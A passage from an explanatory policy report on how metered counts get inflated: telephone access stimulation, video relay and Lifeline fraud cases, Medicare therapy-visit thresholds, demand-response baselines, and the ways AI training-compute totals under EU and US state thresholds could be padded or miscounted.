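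In 2020 the FCC dealt with this mainly by cutting the charges. It phased out the charge at the caller's exchange over three years and replaced the tandem and transport charges with a single nationwide rate of at most 0.1 cents a minute. Local companies also charge for looking up where to send each toll-free call, and the FCC capped that charge at 0.02 cents and allowed it only once per call.

At 0.1 cents a minute, a million minutes of toll-free calls bring in no more than $1,000 in tandem and transport charges. Verizon's 2010 figures imply $33,000 to $44,000 for a million minutes of stimulated incoming calls, although they cover a different set of charges. The FCC didn't cut the rate to zero because some intermediate carriers have no callers of their own to bill and would have gone unpaid.

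### Internet-based companies and the 2023 rules

The 2019 rules applied to local telephone companies serving end users. Some access stimulators responded by putting an internet-based phone provider between the local company and the conference line, or by transferring the conference line's numbers to such a provider. They then claimed that the calls no longer went to a company covered by the rules. In 2021 the FCC found that Wide Voice had inserted an internet-based provider into the route solely to avoid its obligations.

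AT&T reported that it was delivering about 400 million minutes a month to internet-based providers, roughly twice as many as before the 2019 rules. The total probably includes many ordinary calls, and the FCC's account gives no dollar cost, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate of $60 million to $80 million a year. The figure still supports Verizon's complaint that access stimulation had changed form without shrinking much.

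In 2023 the FCC extended two of the existing tests to internet-based providers. A provider meets the first if it shares revenue and has either a 3:1 traffic ratio or doubled traffic, and the second if it has a 6:1 ratio without sharing revenue. Once a provider meets either test, the companies that carry calls to it can no longer bill long-distance carriers for tandem switching and transport at the published rates. They can bill the provider, which can then bill the conference line. Each provider has to calculate its ratios and notify the FCC and the affected companies if it qualifies as an access stimulator.

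An internet-based provider that gets its telephone numbers directly from the national numbering system must certify that it follows the access stimulation rules, among others, or it could lose its authorisation to obtain numbers. This requirement once covered only applications submitted from August 2024. *FCC Adopts Certification Obligations For I-VoIP Providers Who Directly Obtained NANP Numbers* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the FCC has extended it to providers that applied earlier. The extension took effect in March 2026, but the FCC had not set a filing deadline when the article was written.

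### Bill-and-keep

These tests leave the payment in place and try to identify the companies abusing it. The FCC's longer-term solution is to abolish the payment. Under bill-and-keep, each carrier bills its own customers, keeps what it collects and pays nothing to the carrier at the other end of the call. If a carrier's costs exceed what its customers can reasonably pay, an explicit public subsidy makes up the difference.

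The FCC reasons that both people on a call benefit from it, so each should pay for the network they chose. Setting the charge for incoming minutes to zero also removes the motive for access stimulation, because a local company that attracts a billion extra minutes earns nothing from other carriers and still has to handle the calls. It has no access revenue to share with a conference service, which then has to charge its users or find the money elsewhere.

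The 2010s offer good evidence that cutting the charges works. As charges at local exchanges fell towards zero, they stopped driving access stimulation, and companies moved on to the tandem and transport charges that remained. This also shows the weakness of cutting charges in stages, because each charge left in place became more attractive.

In February 2026 the FCC proposed to move all remaining access charges to bill-and-keep, including the 0.1-cent toll-free charge. A January draft would have cut them to zero over 24 months, by about a third at a time, according to Mondaq's *FCC Launches Sweeping "All-IP Future" Rulemaking* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had already predicted that access stimulation would probably become moot once the change was complete, but the FCC asked whether companies might still find reasons to insert unnecessary businesses into the route during or after the transition.

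Rural carriers oppose the plan as it stands. NTCA (2026) argued in May that access charges and the related subsidies had helped its members invest in internet-based networks, and that the proposal would make those investments harder to plan. It had earlier estimated that the reforms would eliminate $60 million in access charges. The FCC is also considering phasing out the fund that compensates local companies for access revenue they lost after 2011, so rural carriers have reason to doubt that a subsidy would replace the lost revenue. Cole (2026) reported in *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* that they were still pressing the FCC in October over the cost of the wider move to internet-based networks.

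Bill-and-keep also works only if both companies have customers they can charge. Some services are for people who shouldn't have to pay the full cost, so a public fund or an insurer pays the provider instead. Setting that payment to zero would stop the abuse but also end the service.

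## Relay calls, phone subsidies, therapy visits and electricity

A deaf person who signs can phone a hearing person through a video relay service. The caller signs to an interpreter over a webcam, and the interpreter speaks to the hearing person by phone and signs back the reply. The caller pays nothing. In the United States, a public fund pays the relay company by the minute, and telephone companies finance the fund through fees on their customers' bills.

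A relay company therefore earns more the longer its interpreters stay on the line. American programmes that subsidise poor people's phones, treat patients at home and pay factories to save electricity have had a similar weakness, because each paid according to a count that the recipient could raise.

### Paid callers on the video relay service

In November 2009 federal prosecutors charged 26 people with defrauding the relay fund. The fund was paying about $390 an hour for calls, according to the Department of Justice's *Twenty-six Charged in Nationwide Scheme to Defraud the FCC's Video Relay Service*. That is $6.50 a minute, or about 160 times the 4 cents in the earlier example of a rural access charge. A caller on a conference line generates only $2.40 an hour at 4 cents a minute, so the conference-line scheme needs people who want to talk anyway, while a company receiving $390 an hour can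 afford to hire callers.

Prosecutors described a chain of suppliers around Viable Communications, a relay company in Maryland. Other firms ran call centres for Viable, and their owners and staff allegedly made or processed calls whose only purpose was to run up minutes. People in the business called these "run calls" or "rest calls". Viable's owner, John Yeh, allegedly paid an Arizona man to generate minutes, who allegedly paid two others to make the calls. A Florida company allegedly passed off some of its calls as marketing.

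According to its indictment, a California firm called Deaf Studio 29 paid employees to make calls through one relay company, which gave the firm 20 to 25% of what the fund paid for those calls. On those terms, the firm received $78 to $97.50 for each hour of calls, and the relay company kept at least $292.50. If the interpreter and equipment cost $150 an hour (a made-up figure), the relay company would have cleared more than $140 an hour.

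People at several points in the chain later pleaded guilty. Yeh and his brother Joseph did so in 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Owner and a Former Executive of Indicted Video Relay Services Company*. Call-centre defendants also pleaded guilty, as did one of the alleged paid callers, whom the department's *Four Former Owners and Employees* names as Robert Rubeck. The department's *Two Individuals Plead Guilty to Defrauding FCC Video Relay Service Program* reports the guilty plea of Ellen Thompson of Deaf Studio 29.

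Two more Viable executives admitted to a conspiracy that defrauded the fund of more than $2.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Executives of Indicted Video Relay Services Company Plead Guilty*. At $390 an hour, $2.5 million is about 6,400 hours of calls, which ten people calling eight hours a day could produce in 80 working days. Prosecutors put the losses across all the indictments in the tens of millions of dollars.

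The claims were false because nobody was using the calls to communicate. More accurate timing wouldn't have caught any of them, since an interpreter could be on the line for every minute the company billed. To prove that a claim was false, an investigator has to know what the callers said to each other or find out that somebody was paying them. The FBI, postal inspectors and the FCC's inspector general investigated together. On the day of the arrests, the FCC's chief of staff said the agency had already begun work on better safeguards and would follow through.

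### Manufactured use of Lifeline phones

Lifeline is a federal programme that spends nearly $2 billion a year on discounted phone service for people on low incomes. It pays phone companies monthly for the customers they serve. To keep the programme from paying for unused phones, companies must drop customers who go 30 days without using their phones and stop claiming for them.

In effect, each line has its own small threshold that a single use meets, so the count is unusually easy to inflate. A Lifeline company needs only one use of each phone to get paid, whereas a relay company had to fill whole hours with calls.

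The US government alleged in a civil case that Q Link Wireless, a Florida company, kept claiming subsidies for customers who weren't using their phones, including some who had no activated phone (Department of Justice, *Q Link Wireless LLC and Issa Asad to Pay More than $110M*). The government said that Q Link and its owner, Issa Asad, "manufactured cellphone activity" for these customers and received about $38.4 million in improper payments between February 2018 and October 2019. That is about $1.8 million a month, or some 183,000 idle lines if the subsidy were $10 per line per month.

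The company also gave the FCC false records of customers' usage. Some of the phones in those records were in the FCC's possession at the time, so the agency knew that no customer was using them. An auditor who holds a few units and knows their true usage can test the records without checking every customer.

In October 2024, Q Link and Asad pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving wire fraud and theft of government money, over conduct related to the civil allegations. IRS's *Nationwide telecommunications provider and its CEO plead guilty* (2024) describes a years-long scheme to steal more than $100 million from Lifeline, so the $38.4 million covers only part of it. The rest may not all have come from invented usage. According to Communications Daily's *Q Link CEO Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for USF Fraud* (2025), the Justice Department also accused the company of misleading the FCC about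 how many people had signed up and of using "coercive marketing techniques" to stop customers from leaving.

Asad's five-year sentence, imposed in July 2025, also covered laundering money from a separate fraud. He and the company agreed to pay $110.6 million in all. The FCC had withheld tens of millions of dollars from Q Link as the investigation escalated, according to a statement in TV Technology's *Q Link CEO Issa Asad Pleads Guilty to Stealing $100 Million-Plus*. The FCC barred Asad from its programmes for life in December 2025. He personally made more than $15 million from fraudulent Lifeline schemes between 2013 and 2021, according to its *Notice of Debarment* (2025).

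The government removed a company that had cheated on the 30-day rule, but it had not changed the rule by the time the case ended.

### Therapy visits at the payment thresholds

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, covers nursing and therapy at home for patients who can't easily go out. From 2000 it paid home health agencies a set amount for each 60-day episode of care, and more if the patient had at least 10 therapy visits. *Prepare for Change to Therapy Threshold*, an AAPC article for medical billing staff, cites an estimate that the tenth visit added $2,500 to the payment, though a consultant thought it was closer to $2,000.

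This was a notch of the kind described earlier. Suppose a therapist thinks a patient needs eight visits, and each visit costs the agency $100. Two more visits cost $200 and bring in at least $2,000. An eleventh visit costs another $100 and brings in nothing, so an agency that cares only about money stops at ten.

The national figures fit this reasoning. MedPAC's *Home health services* (2011), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, found that the number of home health episodes with 10 to 13 therapy visits rose by about 90% between 2002 and 2007, while the total number of episodes rose by only about 41%. The shares of episodes with slightly fewer or slightly more visits barely changed.

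In 2008 Medicare replaced the single threshold with nine smaller ones. The new scale paid less than before for 10 to 13 visits and more for numbers of visits above or below that range. Agencies adjusted within a year.

| Therapy visits in an episode | Change in payment, 2008 | Change in episodes, 2008 | Change in number of episodes, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | Up 30% | Share rose from 8.6% to 11.6% | Up 11% |
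| 10 to 13 | Down | Number fell by about 28% | Down about 1% |
| 14 or more | Up 26% | Share rose from 12% to 14.5% | Up more than 20% |

It's hard to think of a medical explanation for this, because some patients would have had to start needing fewer visits, and others more, in the same year that Medicare began paying better for both. Medicare's administrators concluded that a significant part of the change was a "behavioral response" to the payments. MedPAC acknowledged that some patients may have been sicker, but noted that the best-paid groups were still growing in 2009, when episodes with 20 or more visits rose by 30%.

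The Senate Finance Committee began investigating the four largest home health companies in May 2010. Benesch's *Senate Finance Committee Report on Therapy Utilization in Home Health* (2011) says a *Wall Street Journal* article had accused agencies of gaming the payments. The committee's staff found that visit counts at all four companies clustered at or just above the points that triggered a bonus. At Amedisys, episodes with exactly 10 visits fell from 9.1% of therapy episodes in 2007 to 4.9% in 2008, while those with exactly 6 and exactly 14 increased, according to AAPC's *Publicly Traded Companies Changed Therapy Utilization in Response to Reimbursement*.

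Clustering alone can't show what managers intended, but the committee also obtained internal documents. The Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Uncover Gaming of the Medicare System by For-Profit Home Health* (2011) reports that those from Amedisys, LHC Group and Gentiva contained evidence of a strategy directed from the top. Managers encouraged therapists to reach 10 visits, an "A-Team" worked on programmes to target the most profitable treatment patterns, and a ranking system made managers compete with one another.

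The fourth company, Almost Family, said that its head office didn't dictate care plans and that the report had essentially cleared it of pressuring staff. LHC had already settled a Justice Department case that was partly about whether its therapy was medically necessary. Both accounts appear in AAPC's *Home Care Companies Stand By Their Practices*.

It is much less clear how much of the therapy was useless. The visits took place, and an extra physiotherapy session may help an elderly patient. Government auditors who reviewed claims with 10 to 12 visits rejected between 22% and 88% of them, depending on the audit. The range may be that wide because the auditors reviewed very different agencies or judged need by different standards.

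MedPAC recommended in March 2011 that Medicare stop paying by the number of therapy visits, and the Senate committee also called for moving away from that method. Medicare's administrators proposed the change in 2017 but withdrew the proposal five months later. Congress required the change by law in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. Medicare now pays for 30 days of care at a time, based on the patient's diagnosis, physical abilities and other characteristics.

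By 2023 patients got 8.8 therapy visits per stay. MedPAC's *The impact of recent changes to the home health prospective payment system* (2026) estimates that they would have had 11.2 if earlier trends had continued, a difference of 2.4 visits, or 21%. The commission doesn't attribute all of this to the new payment rule, which took effect a few weeks before the pandemic. Nursing visits also fell 9.8% below trend, although Medicare hadn't changed how it paid for them. If the same outside causes, such as staff shortages, reduced therapy by the same proportion, they would account for about 1.1 of the missing visits, and the payment rule would account for the other 1.3 or so.

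Patients don't seem to have suffered. Their mobility and ability to care for themselves at discharge were about what MedPAC would have expected under the old system, and preventable hospital admissions were lower, though slightly fewer stays ended with the patient remaining at home or elsewhere in the community. These results suggest that the lost visits weren't doing much good, but the measures are broad and the comparison relies on projected trends.

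The new rule could have led agencies to inflate a different count, the number of 30-day periods. MedPAC checked for this and found 2.7 periods per patient against an expected 2.6, a difference it considered too small to matter. Removing the thresholds took away a reason to provide needless visits, but Medicare still paid agencies far more than the care cost, leaving them an average margin of 24.1% on these Medicare patients in 2023.

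### Electricity savings measured from an inflated baseline

When demand for electricity is high, paying a factory to use less can be cheaper than running another power station. This is called demand response. A meter records how much the factory uses, but the grid operator has to estimate how much it would have used otherwise. The operator bases this estimate, called the baseline, on the factory's past consumption, and pays for the difference between the baseline and the metered use. A factory can therefore earn more by cutting its use or by raising its baseline.

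In 2007 New England's grid operator, ISO New England, set a new participant's baseline by averaging the participant's hourly consumption over five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, but skipped days when it had accepted the participant's offer to cut consumption. A participant whose offers were accepted every day could keep its original baseline indefinitely.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, generated some of its electricity and bought the rest from the grid. During its five baseline days in July 2007, it turned down one of its generators by about 3 megawatts between 7 am and 6 pm, the hours the programme covered, so its purchases from the grid rose from about 16 megawatts to about 19. The extra electricity cost the mill roughly $10,000, according to the *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices American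 wholesale electricity markets.

Lincoln then went back to running the generator normally, so it appeared to have cut its consumption. It offered this saving on almost every working day at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the programme allowed. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted and the inflated baseline mostly stayed in place. The first day's saving earned $5,015. By February 2008 the operator had paid $445,901, of which Lincoln got $379,016. Constellation, the energy company that had enrolled Lincoln, kept the other 15%.

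A relay company had to pay for every extra minute, while Lincoln paid $10,000 once, for five days, and collected for six months. Its return was about 38 to 1.

A larger Maine mill, Rumford Paper, did much the same. *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (Portland Press Herald, 2020) reports allegations that its energy consultant, Richard Silkman, advised it to set a false baseline. FERC (2013) found that electricity consumers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened, and that Rumford received $2.84 million of that. FERC later ordered Silkman's firm, Competitive Energy Services, to give up $166,841, or 5% of what consumers had paid.

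ISO New England's market monitor spotted the problem and referred Rumford and the consultancy to FERC, which began investigating them in March 2008, according to the Sun Journal. The operator had already proposed a higher minimum bid on 5 February. By 11 February the minimum had risen from $50 to $121, and Lincoln never had another offer accepted.

With the higher minimum, participants' offers would succeed less often, so the operator would update their baselines more often. The change didn't correct the way baselines were set, and the operator said that redesigning them could take from several months to more than a year. A company making real reductions would also have found it harder to sell them.

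Lincoln said in its defense that no rule specified how to treat its own generator when setting a baseline, that the generator was unreliable, and that neither the operator nor Constellation had objected. It also argued that a mill that generates its own power already reduces demand on the grid, so its baseline should be its consumption with the generator turned down.

The last argument has some logic, since a mill with its own generator does take less from the grid than one without. But the programme was paying for changes in behaviour, and Lincoln would have run the generator without being paid. FERC noted that Lincoln had reduced its generation only in the hours that counted, at a loss, and then offered reductions it did not intend to make. FERC held that this was fraud even if no specific rule prohibited it, and imposed a $5 million penalty on top of repayment.

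Demand response has led to further enforcement cases. MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, also pays some participants for the difference between a baseline and their actual use, according to Utility Dive. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) settled an investigation into five years of participation in MISO's programme by the industrial gas company Linde. Another company, Ketchup Caddy, registered customers for the programme without telling them, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024).

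### Who raised the count, and what stopped them

| Case | Counted unit | Who produced the extra units | Invented or real | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video relay | Minute of an interpreted call | Paid callers and outside call centres | Real minutes, sham conversations | Prosecution of the people involved |
| Lifeline | Phone used at least once in 30 days | The phone company | Invented | Withheld payments, prosecution and a ban |
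| Home health | Therapy visit | The agencies' own therapists | Real, but some probably needless | A changed payment rule |
| Demand response | Electricity use below a baseline | The mills, one of them on a consultant's advice | Real purchases, then invented savings | A changed bidding rule, with penalties years later |

Only the relay companies clearly bought the counted unit from outsiders. They employed interpreters but needed people to make calls, much as rural telephone companies needed conference lines to attract calls. Q Link could manufacture phone activity itself, the home health agencies already had therapists, and the mills could turn down their own generators. Rumford paid for advice rather than volume. Companies seem to bring in a third party mainly when they can't produce the unit alone.

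Buying from outsiders is also risky for the buyer, because every supplier knows about the deal. In the relay case, those who pleaded guilty ranged from the head of a company to a man accused of making calls for money. A company that inflates its own count has fewer people who could expose it, but its internal documents can still be used as evidence, as happened to the home health companies.

Better metering would have helped most in the Lifeline case, because Q Link supplied the usage records itself. But a phone network's own logs would still have recorded any call or text that Q Link actually placed on a customer's behalf. In the other cases, as with Northern Ireland's boilers, the basic measurement could be accurate.

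Prosecution works best when somebody has lied, for example by fabricating phone records. FERC's reasoning about Lincoln extends this to accurate meter readings that accompany a dishonest offer. A tenth therapy visit is harder to prosecute because the visit took place, the bill was correct, and the government has to argue patient by patient that the visit was unnecessary. Changing the payment rules affected every home health agency at once, without requiring proof of intent.

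A rule change can also be much faster than a penalty. New England's operator cut off Lincoln's payments within a week of proposing its new minimum bid, and FERC's penalty followed five and a half years later. But rule changes can also be slow, and Medicare took nearly nine years to act on MedPAC's recommendation.

How much of a penalty the government can collect matters more than its size. Lincoln's $5 million penalty was about 13 times its gain, so the scheme would have lost money on average if the chance of getting caught was above roughly 7%. FERC also set a $10 million penalty for Rumford, but the mill was bankrupt. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), FERC accepted $3.04 million to cover both the penalty and the repayment of profits, only $200,000 more than Rumford had received. If a company could count on such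 terms, the same scheme would make money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 93%.

The consultant and his firm also settled for much less than FERC had demanded, agreeing in 2020 to pay $1.475 million over seven years. FERC had imposed penalties of $7.5 million on the firm and $1.25 million on Silkman personally, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

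## Training compute: what outsiders can and cannot add

Training compute rises only when operations go into building a model, and the model's developer decides what goes in. An outsider can contribute only if the developer accepts the contribution, for example by buying machine-written training data. A relay company, by contrast, could hire callers to raise its count because every minute of conversation counted. Padding training compute is also expensive. Renting enough chips to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and it's hard to find anyone who would gain that much from it.

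### Two ways to estimate a training total

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set out two methods for calculating the figure that developers report. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

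One starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It is the earlier rule of thumb, written as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter for each token, two are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

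The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, and H is the peak number of operations each can perform per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

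Both methods rely on the developer's own figures, and a small change in an assumption can change the result a lot. Raising the assumed utilisation from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter. The first formula can produce much larger errors because it works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, while many large models use only a fraction of them at a time. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its total is about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, which is 20 times too high.

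The Commission accepts any method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold, while believing the true total might be as low as 7.7 × 10^24. Performing enough extra operations to get from that lower total to the threshold would cost about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour, but a high estimate is free. However, the developer must document its assumptions, and it can't honestly report the higher figure if it knows the lower one is right.

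### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The largest part is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge general dataset. Developers then add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well.

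California's definition is much shorter. Like the federal FRONTIER Act's, it covers the original training run and the developer's later modifications, according to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. New York first passed a definition that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but adopted California's almost word for word in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

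| Activity | EU total for the systemic-risk test | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including outputs the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
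| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the separate models that go into a merged model | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The EU counts compute used on discarded work only if other results of the same work went into the model. If a developer generates 100 essays and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find those ten. If the essays are all poor and the team abandons the method, none of it counts. A company therefore couldn't raise its EU total simply by running failed experiments.

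In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations, generating the answers took 10^23, and training the student on them took 10^24. If the answers stay private, the student's EU total is 1.1 × 10^24, which includes generating the answers but not training the teacher. The two US state definitions don't mention teacher models or synthetic data. The natural reading is that generating data isn't part of a "training run", but neither definition explicitly excludes it.

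### Customers' requests and chat logs

Customers' requests leave a finished model's parameters unchanged, so they add nothing to its training compute. It is less clear whether they count toward a new model's total if the developer later trains that model on its chat logs. The answers in those logs are model-generated text, and the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Read literally, that could include the compute used for the original conversations, perhaps even those the developer looked at and discarded. The better argument for leaving it out is that the company used that compute to serve customers and would have done so even if it had never trained the new model. None of the Commission's examples settles the question.

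Even on the literal reading, paid conversations would be a poor way to raise a count. The one-cent conversation in the earlier example took about 4 × 10^14 operations, so 10^25 operations would take about 25 billion conversations and cost $250 million. Renting the chips would cost about one-eighteenth as much. The developer could also defeat the scheme by not training on the logs.

### Data, contractors and partners

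Outside data is a more promising way to add training compute, because a developer that buys data intends to train on it. Human-written data adds only the operations used to train on it. Under the EU rule, machine-written data can also add the compute used to generate it, because the rule doesn't distinguish between data the developer generated and data it bought.

Suppose a developer buys a trillion tokens of private synthetic text from a vendor that generated it with a 100-billion-parameter model. Generating that text took 2 × 10^23 operations. If the vendor kept only one in every 100 tokens it generated, it used 2 × 10^25 operations in total, which alone would put the developer's model over the EU threshold. The developer may have no way to check how much text the vendor discarded. The vendor could exaggerate the amount without spending anything, and this would raise the developer's total,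 although the developer could demand records or refuse the data. If the vendor published the data, the compute used to generate it would no longer count toward the developer's total.

When a company trains a model on answers bought from another company's model, the compute used to generate those answers counts toward the buyer's training total if the answers stay private. The seller's training total doesn't change, so nobody can push a rival over a training-compute threshold by buying its answers.

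Contractors can add a lot of training compute through reinforcement learning. The Commission treats development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle, so work the developer commissions counts toward its total even when it runs on another company's chips. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of the EU threshold before the software adjusts any parameters. A contractor could double that compute by asking for 2,000 attempts at each problem, but the developer owns the model and would normally see the bill.

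In a joint project, the partners' training compute counts toward a single total for the model. The Commission decides case by case which partner is responsible, but expects it usually to be the coordinator. A partner could increase the total by running its part of the training for longer than necessary, or by contributing a model of its own for merging. If one partner's model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and the other's took 5 × 10^24, a model that combines their parameters has a total of at least 1.1 × 10^25 and crosses the EU threshold, although neither original did.

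### Fine-tuning by customers and other companies

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies examples and the developer's computers produce a customised version. The European Commission decides case by case whether the developer or the customer modified the model, and treats control of the model's parameters as a possible clue. That would point to the developer in this case, although the customer requested and paid for the work.

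Customers usually add little compute by fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, so even 10,000 such jobs would total only 6 × 10^23. Adding the jobs together would also make little sense, because each customer gets a separate version and no single model receives all that training.

When a company further trains another company's model on its own account, the Commission normally holds it responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission noted in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

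Suppose company A trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and company B adds another 3.1 × 10^24. That is more than one-third of the original compute, so B becomes responsible for the new version. B's version probably has a total of 1.21 × 10^25, because the Commission also counts the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into a model. B would then face the systemic-risk duties, but A would not, because its total stays at 9 × 10^24.

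If A's model was already over the EU threshold, the Commission presumes that B's version poses systemic risk once B uses more than a third of the compute that A used to train the original. If A used 3 × 10^25 operations, B would need just over 10^25. If B doesn't know A's total and can't estimate it, B's limit is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In every version of the test, a company that modifies a model can trigger the added obligations only for itself.

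The American laws are narrower. California's text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly doesn't qualify. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

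An earlier Californian bill, *SB 1047*, would have applied to more of these companies because it set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

### What padding would cost

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. The costs in the table are based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour, not a market quotation. Doubling the rent would double every figure in the last column.

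| Operations added | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of the EU threshold) | 2.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 (US threshold) | 70 million | $140 million |

Newer chips perform more operations an hour, but they can also cost more to rent. If a chip were 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and rented for $5 an hour, these costs would not change.

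Someone who cared only about the count could accumulate operations more cheaply than an ordinary developer. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and the state laws don't distinguish by precision either. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are the basis for the peak of 989 trillion. A run designed to keep the chips busy, regardless of what the model learned, might also reach 80% utilisation instead of 40%. Together, the lower precision and higher utilisation would cut the cost of 10^26 operations to about $35 million and of 10^25 to about $3.5 million.

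A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of genuine training compute needs only another 5 × 10^23 to reach the EU threshold. Adding that much would cost $700,000 even without these tricks.

### Who would pay it

A rival that wanted to push a competitor into the stricter category could secretly pay a data vendor to generate far more text than necessary, so that the competitor's EU total rose when it trained on the result. The 2 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example would cost about $28 million. The competitor would then have to evaluate its model for systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are a nuisance, but a large developer may already do much of this work.

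If its model crosses the EU threshold, the competitor can also argue that the model isn't among the most advanced and so shouldn't carry the extra duties. The European Commission then considers the model's test results and other evidence of its abilities alongside its compute. The competitor has a good argument if the padding added operations without adding ability, but it has to prove its case and comply until the Commission agrees.

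The harm might not last long, because a competitor close enough to the EU threshold to be pushed over it may well cross it with its next model. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

A developer might instead want to raise its own total to look like one of the leaders. New York's regulator will publish a list of large frontier developers that file the required statement, and being on it could carry some prestige. But a company needs more than $500 million in revenue to qualify as large, and it has to pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. It could also spend the $140 million on advertising or on training a better model.

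California's definition includes someone who has started training and intends to use enough compute, so a company could arguably get the basic label more cheaply by starting a run and later abandoning it. The company would receive no payment for the label alone, and a false claim about its plans could mislead investors.

A contractor that charges by the chip-hour has the clearest financial motive to waste compute. If it rents chips for $2 an hour and bills the developer $3, it earns $1 for every wasted hour. A million needless hours would earn it $1 million and add 1.4 × 10^24 operations to the developer's total. The contractor wouldn't care about the threshold and might not know that the developer was near it. The same kind of margin made telephone minutes and relay calls worth buying, but the long-distance carriers and the relay fund had to pay regulated rates. A developer can negotiate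 a fixed price, ask for the logs or hire another contractor.

### Seven principles for counting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven general principles for what to count and how to report it. Like *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), it focuses mainly on undercounting. Some of its principles would also make inflation harder, but one would make it easier.

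Casper and colleagues start by counting everything the developer spends on developing the final system, including abandoned branches and the training of teacher models. They give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another model whose outputs helped to train it. The Commission's draft guidelines would have counted teacher models, which Casper and colleagues supported, but the final guidelines exclude them.

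A broad count closes this loophole but creates more ways to inflate the total. If abandoned branches count, a developer can raise its total by training a second version of its model and deleting it. Under the final EU guidelines, the deleted version adds nothing if staff learned from it but none of it went into the finished model.

The researchers would not count the compute used to make open resources that a developer gets for free, because anyone can use these resources and records of how they were made are often poor. This would also stop a rival from publishing a model with heavily padded training compute to raise the total of everyone who built on it. The researchers suggest an exception for resources that the developer released shortly before the project, perhaps within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start its count from zero.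 Resources that a developer buys would still count, as would work by its formal partners, whom the researchers treat as part of the same developer.

Safety work is also exempt if it doesn't make the model more capable. Examples include filtering child abuse images out of training data and training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without the exemption, a developer just under a threshold might skip such work to stay below it. Casper and colleagues would make the exemption optional, but a developer that wanted a higher count could then describe safety work as ordinary training. The exemption would have to be compulsory to prevent that inflation.

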